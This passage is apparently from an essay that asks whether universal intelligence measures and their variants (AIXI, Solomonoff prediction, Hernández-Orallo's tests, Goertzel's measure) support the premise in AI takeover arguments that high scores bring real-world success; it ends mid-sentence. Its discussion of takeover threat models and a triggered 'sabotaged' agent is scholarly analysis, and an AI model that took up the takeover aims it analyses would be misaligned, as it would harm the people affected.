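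This reply supports the claim that, among the agents people actually build, those with higher scores tend to do better in the physical and social world. This correlation is a weaker claim than strict entailment, which the reply can't establish. If even one possible agent could have a high score and still fail in a given environment, however contrived that agent is, then the score doesn't entail success there. But the sabotaged agent is hardly evidence against the correlation, just as an imaginary genius who panics in exams is no evidence against the predictive power of intelligence tests.

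An argument for AI takeover needs only a strong enough correlation between a high score and success in complex environments, not a guarantee. But the correlation has to hold for machines, and the evidence from people may not carry over to them. Legg and Hutter warn against giving machines tests designed for humans, because such tests rely on the test-taker being more than a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions. That is a safe assumption about a human, or even an ape, but a computer could be just such a collection. Genewein and colleagues add that the abilities of real AI systems may well be "jagged" compared with those of people, far ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

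## Why might skill in simple environments carry over to the real world?

Legg and Hutter infer that an agent with a very high score will also do reasonably well in many complex environments. The weights alone do little to support this, but a defender of the measure can make a stronger case from what an agent must do to earn such a score. No fixed habit succeeds in all simple environments, so an agent that does well across the whole range has to work out from its observations which one it is in. If it has a general method for doing this, the same method may also work in complex environments, though more slowly.

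### How learning makes up for a tiny weight

AIXI gives an environment of 1,000 bits a starting probability of 2^(−1000). This low probability hinders learning much less than it seems to, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program determines an environment's output, which arrives one bit per round. Under a rival 10-bit hypothesis, each output bit is a fair coin toss. The rival starts out 2^990 times as probable. But each bit that arrives is certain under the true program and has probability one half under the rival, so every round doubles the odds in favour of the true program. After 990 rounds the two are equally probable, and after 1,000 the true program is 1,024 times as probable. Catching up takes longer when the evidence is weaker, about 69,000 observations if each one favours the true program by only 1%.

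AIXI predicts with a weighted average of all its hypotheses, so it can predict well without identifying the true program. The average includes the true environment μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)). AIXI therefore gives any sequence of observations at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. If we count an event of probability 2^(−n) as n bits of surprise, AIXI's total surprise is at most K(μ) bits more than that of an observer who knew μ from the start, however long the sequence. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses the same kind of inequality for narrower sets of hypotheses.

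In the example, an observer who knows the program is never surprised, so AIXI's total surprise is at most 1,000 bits. Each time AIXI favours the wrong bit, it adds at least one bit to that total, so it can make at most 1,000 such mistakes, even in an endless sequence.

For environments that involve chance, there is a theorem by Ray Solomonoff, who invented this method of prediction in the 1960s:

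Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here qₜ is the true probability that the bit in round t will be 1, given all earlier bits, and pₜ is the probability the weighted average gives. E is the average over the sequences μ could produce, and the sum runs over all rounds. The proof uses the limit on surprise. A forecast that differs from the true probability by d adds, on average, at least 2d²/ln 2 extra bits of surprise, and the extra bits can't total more than K(μ).

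For an environment of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. The forecast is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 34,700 rounds on average. In a life of a billion rounds, that is fewer than one in 28,000.

An agent that merely scores well has no such guarantee. The proof works because AIXI's average includes every computable environment. An agent that leaves the true environment out of its hypotheses may never predict it well, and if that environment is complex, leaving it out may hardly lower the agent's score. The sabotaged twin of AIXI could make all of AIXI's predictions and still fail, because it ignores them once it has seen its trigger. The learning argument supports trust in agents that learn roughly as AIXI does, but a good score is only indirect evidence that an agent learns that way.

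No real system can average over all programs, but a related result covers any rule that a learner finds. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use it to explain why neural networks succeed on new data. If a learner chooses a rule of K bits to fit n examples, then with 99% probability the rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the old ones by at most the square root of (K ln 2 + ln 100)/(2n). For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this is about 6 percentage points. The result assumes that all examples come independently from the same source. An agent's experience is different because its actions affect what it sees later.

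### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's bound can also apply to an agent that acts, but it covers only the results of the actions the agent takes. In the playground slide game, an agent that always rests at the bottom can soon predict its small rewards perfectly, but it never finds out that sliding brings larger ones. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later. Such an agent may still stop exploring too early, as the example with the safe reward of 1/2 showed.

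The bound also doesn't account for how much harm an error does. One wrong prediction about an irreversible action can ruin an agent's whole future, even if it might make a thousand wrong predictions about the weather without harm.

Prediction may provide most of what a general agent needs. Genewein and colleagues cite recent results showing that AIXI's predictor can, in principle, do most of what its other parts do. Their recipe for a general agent still adds explicit planning to a very general predictor. They leave open how far current AI agents follow this recipe, and they list robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

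### How complex is the physical world?

Solomonoff's bound grows in proportion to K, so it is useful for our world only if the world has a fairly short description. The laws of physics may have one. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, notes that the standard model of particle physics describes all known phenomena except gravity. It has about 20 unexplained parameters, which physicists have to measure. At ten digits each, these would take about 660 bits, plus more for the equations.

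Hutter argues that a theory of everything has to locate the observer as well as state the laws. His example is a very short program that prints all the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). If we encode the whole history of a finite universe as a string of bits, that string appears somewhere in the program's output. But nobody can predict anything with the program without knowing where in the output to look, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as writing out the universe. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises the rule that Hutter draws from this, which is to prefer the theory with the smallest total length when the laws and the observer's location are counted together.

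In our universe, the location takes far fewer bits to specify. Picking one planet out of eight takes 3 bits. If an agent could be in any of 10^90 places, picking one takes about 299 bits. Those 299 bits divide the environment's weight by 10^90 but raise the limit on total squared error by only about 104.

An environment also needs a goal, which adds more bits. Defining a profitable company in terms of particles would take a very long program, but the environment could instead give a reward whenever someone presses a particular button. The program then only has to specify the button, because a simulation of the physical world already includes the person who presses it and what that person wants.

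The score and the learning argument treat complexity very differently. Suppose the laws, the location and the goal together take 5,000 bits to specify, though nobody has calculated the real figure. The environment's weight would then be about 10^−1505, so total failure there would have a negligible effect on the score. Yet AIXI's total squared error in predicting the environment would be at most about 1,730.

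Because quantum physics gives only probabilities, such a short program would leave much of history to chance. It need not determine which species evolved on Earth or who governs which country, so an agent would have to learn these facts by observation. Solomonoff's bound guarantees only that the agent's predictions will approach the best possible for an observer who has seen the same things, and that observer may still know nothing about a document it has never read.

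A short program can also take far too long to run. Hutter calls quantum electrodynamics, which covers all of chemistry, a computational "nightmare". That doesn't matter to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but a real system can't predict an election by simulating atoms. It needs shortcuts, and these may take far more bits to write down than the laws they follow from. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev et al., 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. By definition, the K of the resulting network can't exceed the length of the program that produced it, but the network itself is vastly larger because it stores what the program computed during training. For a system with limited computing power, the world is therefore much harder to learn than the length of its laws suggests.

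Data that people collect for practical purposes offer more direct evidence of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in such datasets, such as the labels identifying what each picture shows. A network that gives the correct label a high probability can encode it in very few bits. For most of the datasets, the encoded labels, the compressed network and the decoding program together took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. Randomly chosen labels would almost never compress this well.

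They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned rules that provably work on new data. This weakens a popular reading of the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. According to one of these theorems, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples if all possible labellings of the data are equally likely. Almost all of those labellings have no pattern, unlike the data people care about.

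These results support the idea that one learner with a preference for simplicity can succeed in many real domains, but they don't show that the world is simple in absolute terms. A dataset that shrinks to a tenth of its size when compressed has clear structure, but it may still take millions of bits to describe.

### Training networks on the output of programs

Researchers can test directly whether this skill carries over by training a neural network on data from artificial programs, which contain no facts about our world, and measuring how well it predicts natural data. Bloem built on a 2024 experiment by Jordi Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and others, in which networks trained on the output of random programs learned to predict other artificial sequences.

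Bloem fed random characters through small neural networks with random settings, so that the output mixed noise with patterns. He trained larger networks on about 20 million such sequences of 512 characters and tested them on real text and computer code without any further training. They did far better than chance and beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five characters before it. Among these networks, the larger ones did better. When Bloem then trained one of these networks on Wikipedia or Linux source code, it reached its final performance about a million examples sooner than a network that started from scratch.

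Bloem's networks did worse on several artificial tasks than on natural text. They failed on one that a universal learner would solve easily, in which six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse order. Their skill at predicting text therefore can't come from having mastered all simple patterns.

Cowsik and colleagues came closer to the simplicity weighting itself by using a tiny programming language that can express any computable process. One network, the generator, wrote programs, and another, the learner, tried to predict their output. They rewarded the generator for programs that extended what the learner had recently been learning. An earlier version rewarded programs whose output was hard to predict, so the generator could earn rewards just by adding random noise.

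The learners had fewer than 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and were never trained on natural data, though the researchers used some text and DNA to choose training settings. The learners' predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power for self-play. For several kinds of data, the improvement curve was about as steep as for networks trained directly on that data. The learners could also pick up new tasks, such as reversing a string, from a few examples with almost perfect accuracy.

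For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on programs drawn at random, with shorter programs more likely, much as in the simplicity weighting. These networks improved far more slowly and showed little ability to learn tasks from examples. Among 164 million of these programs, the researchers found none that produced the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator had found all of these by round 512. So training on simple programs can build skills that carry over to text and images, but a sample drawn by simplicity alone contains few of the programs that build them. An agent that had mastered the whole weighted set would have mastered those programs too, but the experiment suggests that training on programs sampled by simplicity is a slow way to produce such an agent.

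Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that many processes share, such as copying and nesting, from facts about one world. Their method can teach only the shared patterns, and they conclude that the facts must come from interacting with that world.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, reported that such training can help even a system that also learns from a lot of human text. Their artificial data came from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A random rule changes each cell's state according to its neighbours, and the network must work out the rule to predict the next grid. They trained networks on 164 million tokens of this data before training them on text (a token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word in ordinary text). In their main comparisons, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction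 error, by up to 6%, and networks reached the same perplexity with as little as about 63% of the usual data. Starting with the artificial data worked better than starting with the same amount of ordinary text. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed for each, the success rate rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments and at first found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random starting values in part of the network. This change alone improved the ordinary network by 9.0%, and the extra training no longer made a difference. Lee and colleagues had concluded that their gains were not a fragile effect of how the networks start.

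In further experiments, Stern and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in addition to a fixed amount of text. The extra training helped when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best starting values the benefit was gone at a billion. When networks were given equal amounts of computation, using part of it on artificial data never led to better predictions than using all of it on text, even when the text-only networks had to train on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. The largest of these networks had 881 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The networks also began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data when training switched to text.

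These results show that the carry-over has limited use, but they don't refute it. The networks of Bloem and of Cowsik and colleagues had learned nothing from natural data, so their skill at predicting it must have come from artificial programs. The benefit later disappears, probably because a large body of text teaches the same general patterns and also facts about the world that no artificial program contains.

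*PRECOCIAL* (2026) gives further evidence that the shared patterns are real. Its method searches for programs whose output makes good training data for a particular task. Programs selected for two planning puzzles, one about stacking blocks and the other about pushing boxes, prepared networks for text almost exactly as well as programs selected for text did. The puzzles and the text share no subject matter, so *PRECOCIAL* attributes the transfer to general skills such as handling nested structures and keeping track of changes.

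These experiments are encouraging but incomplete evidence for the defence of universal intelligence. Most measure prediction, and even the puzzles are tiny worlds with fixed rules. None measures an agent's universal intelligence and compares it with success in the physical and social world.

### How Genewein and colleagues use the score

In their 2026 report with Genewein and colleagues, Legg and Hutter make a more modest claim than in their original paper. They say their use of the score is "not literal" and use it to show that intelligence lies on a continuous scale with room far above the human level. To explain what counts as superintelligence, they use human tasks instead. One illustration is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

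AIXI is a learning method that starts with no knowledge, while a finished language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. The report therefore argues that a fair comparison should either set AIXI against the model's design and training method, or let AIXI learn from the same data before comparing it with the finished model.

Learning from data answers part of the objection about simple environments. Once AIXI has processed a large library of human text, any environment that would have made this text extremely unlikely loses almost all its weight. Blank-screen games such as the alternating game no longer matter, and AIXI's expectations concentrate on worlds that could have produced the library. The original preference for simplicity still affects how AIXI fills the gaps in its knowledge, but the data mostly determine what it expects.

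However, an average over these updated weights is no longer universal intelligence, which keeps the weights 2^(−K) regardless of what an agent has read. A system that knows a lot about people could score well on the updated average and poorly on the original one. According to the report, AIXI must eventually overtake more specialised systems as the set of tasks broadens, if it has learned from the same data. This is little help in judging performance in a single world, because the broader set includes many tasks unrelated to that world.

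Genewein and colleagues concede that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for this purpose, but they point out that computable tasks include ones that involve cooperation and ones whose rules change over time. They also suggest that training a large model on varied internet data is a limited approximation of universal prediction, and that this approximation improves with scale. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that current methods could lead to superintelligence, although they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

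They also consider changing the measure. It could count only tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, but such a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and require strong assumptions about which tasks to include. A less strict option is to keep every environment but give the relevant ones more weight, for example by choosing a different reference machine.

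## Can the weights be changed so that the physical and social world counts?

Genewein and colleagues suggest choosing a different reference machine. This is a small change to the measure, because it keeps Legg and Hutter's formula and alters only the program lengths. However, the same freedom lets people favour any other environment, whether or not it is relevant.

### What a change of machine can do

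Hibbard proved that for any chosen environment, some reference machine gives it a weight of one half and leaves almost nothing for the rest. Suppose we choose chess. We take an ordinary machine and build a new one that reads programs as follows:

- If the program is the single bit 1, the new machine runs the chess environment.
- If the program begins with 20 zeros, the new machine strips them off and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.
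- If the first 1 comes after 1 to 19 zeros, the new machine runs forever and produces nothing.

Chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. The programs for all other environments begin with 20 zeros, so their combined weight is at most 2^(−20). An agent's score is therefore half its value at chess, plus at most a millionth. On this machine, Deep Blue scores much higher than the table-keeping agent that Legg and Hutter rank above it.

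The change adds 20 bits to the complexity K of every other environment. For a 1,000-bit environment, this is a small increase in K, but it divides the environment's weight by about a million. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) therefore calls the simplicity weighting a "metadefinition", which can produce almost any performance measure depending on the reference machine.

The same trick could give half the weight to the physical world paired with some goal. But someone would first have to write that environment as a program, and the score would then measure success at a single task.

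In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter use this freedom to make AIXI act badly. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, they construct a machine on which AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in a world where deviating from the policy ends all reward forever. Until AIXI deviates, this world behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect, so no observation can count against it. If AIXI gives this world a probability of 99%, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01, so AIXI will do nothing for as long as it expects more than that from doing nothing. AIXI can also end up copying a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although tossing a coin would be right half the time.

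Scores can change just as drastically. On the machine that favours doing nothing, AIXI has the highest score and behaves almost exactly like the idle agent, so the idle agent scores almost as high. An AIXI built on an ordinary machine can also score close to zero on a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

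Another of their machines gives all agents the same intelligence score over a lifetime of m rounds. Its programs begin with m extra bits, one for each round, and a 1 swaps the agent's two possible actions in that round. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so each world that rewards "up" in a given round is matched by one that rewards "down", and neither action is better on average.

These machines are clearly contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule that excludes them. One candidate rule requires short translations in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. This would exclude the machine that makes all agents equal over long lifetimes, because translating to it adds m bits to every program. It would not clearly exclude the machine that favours doing nothing. With a threat of 99%, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits to run there, and the translation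 back needs to describe little more than the ordinary machine and the idle policy. The rule also does not specify which machine counts as ordinary, as Leike and Hutter point out. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines without choosing an ordinary one first. He treated the machines as simulating one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution, but none exists.

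Even machines that nobody has rigged can differ greatly in how much weight they give to simple environments as a group. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives an example in which about 16 environments of up to four bits hold 95% of the weight. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) shows that such figures depend on how programs mark where they end. Suppose a program is a row of characters, with one character reserved for marking the end, and each program describes a different environment. With four-bit characters, 15 of the 16 characters can continue a program, so the combined weight of all programs of a given length is 15/16 that of programs one character shorter. This combined weight halves about every 43 bits with four-bit characters and about every 34,000 bits with 12-bit characters.

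### Adding knowledge of the world

A less drastic change is to make environments that resemble ours easier to describe. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest replacing K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program that produces the environment μ when given background knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. A program for an environment about trade between cities could then look up the cities instead of listing them.

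Suppose an environment takes 10,000 bits to describe, and D supplies 9,000 of them. Its weight rises from 2^(−10,000) to 2^(−1,000), far above that of an unrelated environment that also takes 10,000 bits. But blank-screen games still far outweigh it, because conditioning on D doesn't make their descriptions any longer. So conditioning on D doesn't displace these games, whereas letting AIXI learn from a library does. Conditioning also favours whatever D covers well, and an encyclopaedia contains far more about capital cities than about how hard to push a stiff door.

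Hibbard instead proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical actions and observations. The physical world never repeats exactly, so people predict it by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones. Numbers make this easier. An agent that has thrown a ball with forces of 3 and 5 can guess where a throw of 4 will land, but it would have no basis for the guess if the three actions were unrelated symbols. Short programs that combine arithmetic with "if" statements tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, apart from occasional jumps, which makes the set of environments more like the physical world.

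An ordinary language also has no one-bit program for chess, unless someone adds a command for it. The choice of language still matters because its built-in commands determine which environments have short programs. Hibbard's argument for numbers also concerns physical regularities. A language that can describe moving balls concisely may not make other agents any easier to describe.

### A minimum complexity and an adaptive test

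Hibbard also considers a version of his measure that uses only environments whose size lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit H. The lower limit excludes the simplest environments, so a handful of them can't dominate the score. The upper limit leaves finitely many environments, so their weights no longer have to shrink with size and can even grow. He defends the restriction to finite environments by citing Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits.

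It isn't clear how to choose L. A minimum of 100 bits might exclude many environments on one machine and none on a machine whose programs all begin with 100 extra zeros. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that without simple environments, the test can't distinguish between weak agents, and that testing in larger environments usually takes longer to give a reliable result.

A long description also doesn't make an environment difficult in practice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two actions in which one sequence of n actions leads to a complex world and every other sequence leads to a very simple one. An agent that acts at random finds the complex part with probability 2^(−n). If n is 30, nearly all agents would see only a simple game, however high the minimum complexity is set.

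Their alternative, the *anytime test*, adjusts the complexity to the agent. It starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + R/2, where R is the agent's average reward in that environment, between −1 and 1. An agent that earns 0.4 at level 10 moves up to level 12, and one that earns −0.4 moves down to level 8. The time limit grows by half after every environment, whatever the result. An agent that needs a second for each action therefore can't act in roughly the first 34 environments, but after about 46 it has two minutes for the next one. The examiner can stop at any point, and the score is the average of all rewards so far.

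The update rule also discourages agents from cheating by failing slightly at a harder level so they can return to an easier one and collect more rewards. The level falls in proportion to how badly the agent does, so a large drop requires large negative rewards, which count towards the final average. The test also never uses the same environment twice.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a computable measure, the program's length plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of rounds. They also require environments to meet two conditions. In a *balanced* environment, an agent that acts at random earns zero on average. In a *reward-sensitive* one, the agent's actions can still affect its future rewards at every point, even after an irreversible mistake. This second condition rules out Hutter's "Heaven & Hell" and also ordinary draughts, because some draughts positions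 are lost whatever the player does. Giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25 would help to fix draughts. Changing the scoring can't do the same for death or permanent shutdown in the real world, so the test leaves out mistakes that end an agent's influence completely.

Complex environments count for more here than in Legg and Hutter's measure, because a capable agent spends more of the test in them. But the score is the agent's average reward, not the complexity level it reaches. An agent whose rewards fall to zero at some level may stay around that level while its average falls towards zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect capable agents to keep a positive average, because large environments contain simple parts that an agent can exploit, but they have not confirmed this for their complexity measure. If they are right, simple patterns will still contribute much of the score.

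### Weighting by the complexity of good solutions

Hernández-Orallo later proposed measuring the difficulty of a task by the complexity of its solution. The idea comes from the C-test, an earlier test he helped develop, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has difficulty 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between letters going backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and every second letter going forwards (a, c, e, g). In both cases, a program that generates the sequence is also the solution, so the task and the solution are equally complex.

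An interactive environment can be complex but easy, as when it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo therefore sets a standard for acceptable performance, such as a value of 0.9, and defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that meets that standard. Simpler tasks still get more weight within each level of difficulty, but the levels can all count equally.

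Equal weights for infinitely many difficulty levels would normally make the total infinite, but here an agent scores zero on every level above the length of its own program in bits, so its total is finite. Suppose an agent with an 80-bit program performed acceptably in a task of difficulty 100. Its program would then be an acceptable 80-bit policy for that task, so the task's difficulty would be at most 80.

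This argument leaves out computing time. A short program can play Go perfectly if it has time to try every possible continuation, so Go counts as an easy task when difficulty is measured by length alone. Hernández-Orallo therefore adds the logarithm of the number of computing steps to the length. However, a very short policy that runs for an enormous time can then succeed at tasks of any difficulty, and the total may again be infinite. To prevent this, the tester has to limit the number of steps or the range of difficulties, or let the weights shrink again. Finding the shortest acceptable policy is also very hard. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be more than enough in practice, because searching through policies of that length is already so difficult.

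This weighting answers Hibbard's complaint that difficult questions should earn more credit. Hernández-Orallo says that intuition favours giving difficult levels at least as much weight as easy ones, but that the choice depends on what interests the tester. Two agents can have the same total even if one is better at easy tasks and the other at difficult ones. The measure also doesn't distinguish difficult tasks that matter in our world from those that don't. For example, breaking an artificial code and negotiating a contract could have the same difficulty.

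### Choosing goals and environments directly

Ben Goertzel's proposal addresses relevance openly. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wants a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with some specialisation. He calls it *pragmatic general intelligence*. Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, but Goertzel separates the two and gives each its own weights. We can write his measure as

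Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

where the sum runs over all environments μ and goals g. Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment, and V is how well the agent π achieves it. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the measure assesses performance over the time-scale natural to each goal, so a chess move and a building project need not share a deadline. Goertzel also defines an *efficient* version, which divides performance by the computing effort spent on each goal. A system that succeeds only by trying every possibility would score poorly on it.

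Goertzel's formula allows weights that reflect our world as closely as anyone likes, but the choice of weights can determine which system scores higher. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at running a warehouse and 0.2 at negotiation, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If warehouses get 80% of the weight and negotiation gets 20%, the first system leads by 0.76 to 0.48. If the weights are swapped, the second leads by 0.72 to 0.34. The formula can't settle which weights are right. *Pragmatic general intelligence* is a framework for stating such choices, and a tester still has to find out which goals and environments a system is likely to meet.

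In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposed one way to choose the weights, which is to measure simplicity by how easily a community of agents with bodies can communicate something to each other, instead of by program length. For example, tying a knot is hard to describe in code but easy to show to someone with hands and a piece of rope. Many everyday physical and social tasks would then count as simple and get a lot of weight. The weights would depend on the community, since agents without hands would find the knot much harder to explain.

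### Environments with other agents

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who warned that the original measure might suit Mars better than Earth, don't want to copy human surroundings. They try to make social environments common by a general rule, which they call the *Darwin-Wallace distribution* after the two discoverers of natural selection. It works in five steps:

1. Choose an environment with room for m agents, giving simpler environments more weight. It must treat all agents alike, so that none has a better body.
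2. Fill it with m agents, again giving simpler programs more weight.
3. Let them interact. At every step, each agent may die, with a probability that is lower the higher its average reward has been.
4. Replace the dead with new agents. Occasionally replace the whole environment too, but keep the agents.
5. After i steps, use the probabilities of the surviving agents, together with the original weights of the environments, as the new distribution.

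The number i is the *degree* of the distribution. At degree 0, the other agents are mostly simple programs. At higher degrees, the agent under test more often faces agents that have done well among others. Replacing the environment keeps the survivors from specialising in one set of rules, so lasting success depends on adapting to new rules and to other agents.

At each step, the agent dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is its average reward, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small numbers. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.0001, an agent with an average reward of 0.8 dies with probability 0.0011 per step, while one with an average reward of −0.8 dies with probability 0.0091. The first survives about eight times as long on average.

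Whether this makes sophisticated agents common depends on how dead agents are replaced, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow two methods. The first draws new agents from the original simplicity weights. Survival can then raise an agent's probability by at most a factor of 101, the ratio between the highest and lowest death rates in this example. An agent with a 1,000-bit program starts at about 10^(−301) and can never rise above about 10^(−299). The second method draws new agents from the current distribution, so success compounds much as it does with reproduction. If the average agent earns zero, an agent that earns 0.8 becomes about 0.4% more probable with each step while it is still rare, and could overcome a starting probability of 2^(−1000) in roughly 170,000 steps. Only the second method could make sophisticated agents common in a reasonable number of steps.

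In such a population, an agent gains from working out what others are about to do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this "mind-reading" and distinguish it from fixed habits such as an anteater's way of hunting. The reward rules determine what else the agent has to learn. Agents have to compete when taking a reward uses it up, and they benefit from cooperating when a whole group can share it. This setting is much closer to the social world than a single agent in an empty environment, but it still doesn't include language, institutions or human motives unless something like them emerges.

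Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly, because it uses K for both the environments and the agents, and because some programs never produce their next output. Even with a computable measure in place of K, the tester would still have to average over all combinations of environments and agents, running each for i steps. The tester must also choose two reference machines, the number of agents, the degree, the death rule and how often to replace the environment.

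Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation by testing. Researchers would put agents of unknown ability into shared environments, keep those that earned the most reward, remove most of the others and add new ones. The agents that passed one round would become part of the next, harder test. The process needs no human opponents and could continue beyond the human level. An intelligent agent might do badly among simple agents and be removed early, so researchers would have to give such agents another chance later.

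Agents that predict one another also pose a theoretical problem. Suppose a predator tries to guess where its prey will go, while the prey tries to guess where the predator expects it to go. The better predictor has the advantage, but if both can model any program, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither may ever reach a decision. AIXI has a related problem because it considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable.

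In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues define an ideal agent for this situation. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. To avoid the endless regress, they use a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. Agents with access to the oracle can include one another in their hypotheses and predict one another consistently.

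This approach also changes which social worlds count as simple. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. Weighting whole universes by simplicity therefore favours those in which agents resemble each other. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment's description doesn't include the agent under test, so putting a copy of that agent in the environment adds the agent's full length to the description.

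The resemblance can affect how agents behave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the players are identical programs, an agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it has a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues note that several AI systems built from the same base model would be similar in this way. Their theory gives less reason to expect success with people, who aren't copies of the agent. The theory also describes an ideal agent and provides no usable test, because the oracle is as unattainable as AIXI's knowledge of K.

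### Relevance and neutrality

All these proposals choose which worlds matter, even where the choice seems technical. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that some reference machine could roughly reproduce the Darwin-Wallace distribution within Legg and Hutter's original formula, but finding that machine would amount to defining the distribution. The same holds for Goertzel's weights on environments, as long as a program can calculate them. A tester can therefore state the preference for certain worlds openly or build it into the machine, with much the same effect.

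Researchers disagree about how much the weights should favor the physical and social world. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object to imitating the surroundings of human adults or children without a principled rule, because such a test would be specific to our species and useless far beyond the human level. Hibbard holds that our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world, so a good weighting has to be abstracted from that world. His proof that the original measure never had a neutral starting point partly supports his view, but the lack of neutrality doesn't justify any particular replacement. A tester who gives negotiation 80% of the weight still needs evidence for that figure from outside the formula.

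Choosing relevant weights shifts the burden of proof in a takeover argument from the bridge premise to the earlier step, that machine intelligence will pass the human level. Suppose a tester gives most of the weight to environments in which an agent must persuade people and gain resources against opposition. A high score would then bring those abilities almost by definition, which makes the bridge premise easy to defend. But the earlier step would have to be true of this particular score, and progress in mathematics or text prediction would support it only as far as those skills carry over to persuading people and gaining resources.

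## What have tests built on simple environments shown?

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, but a tester can estimate it from a sample of environments. Legg and Joel Veness built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The test samples simpler environments more often, so its results give some idea of which agents score well under that weighting in practice.

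### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness chose a tiny programming language, BF, as their reference machine. BF has eight commands, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read, write, and start or close a loop. To create an environment, the test strings together random symbols until it draws the one that ends the program. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a given program, so the sampling itself applies the weighting toward simple environments. An agent's estimated score is its average reward over all the environments drawn.

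On each turn, the program can read the agent's recent actions from its input tape, and the program's first two outputs serve as the reward and the observation. An extra command writes a random symbol, so environments can involve chance. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a turn (about 90% stay within the limit). It also discards programs that lack a read or a write command, which removes many of the emptiest environments, which have a lot of weight in the original definition. Each program runs twice, the second time with all rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

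In a test that draws 10,000 programs, a particular 10-bit program will turn up about ten times, but a particular 20-bit program will turn up in only about one test in a hundred. The test will therefore almost never include any particular complex environment, though it will still include some complex environments. In a sample of 200,000 programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more.

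If all ten symbols are equally likely, each carries about 3.3 bits, so Alexander's threshold of 100 bits corresponds to about 30 symbols. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but many environments with 30-symbol programs seemed incomprehensible to them. So on this machine, environments under 100 bits aren't all trivial. That doesn't mean they resemble a physical or social world, since a jumble of arithmetic can also be incomprehensible.

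Legg and Veness compared six agents:

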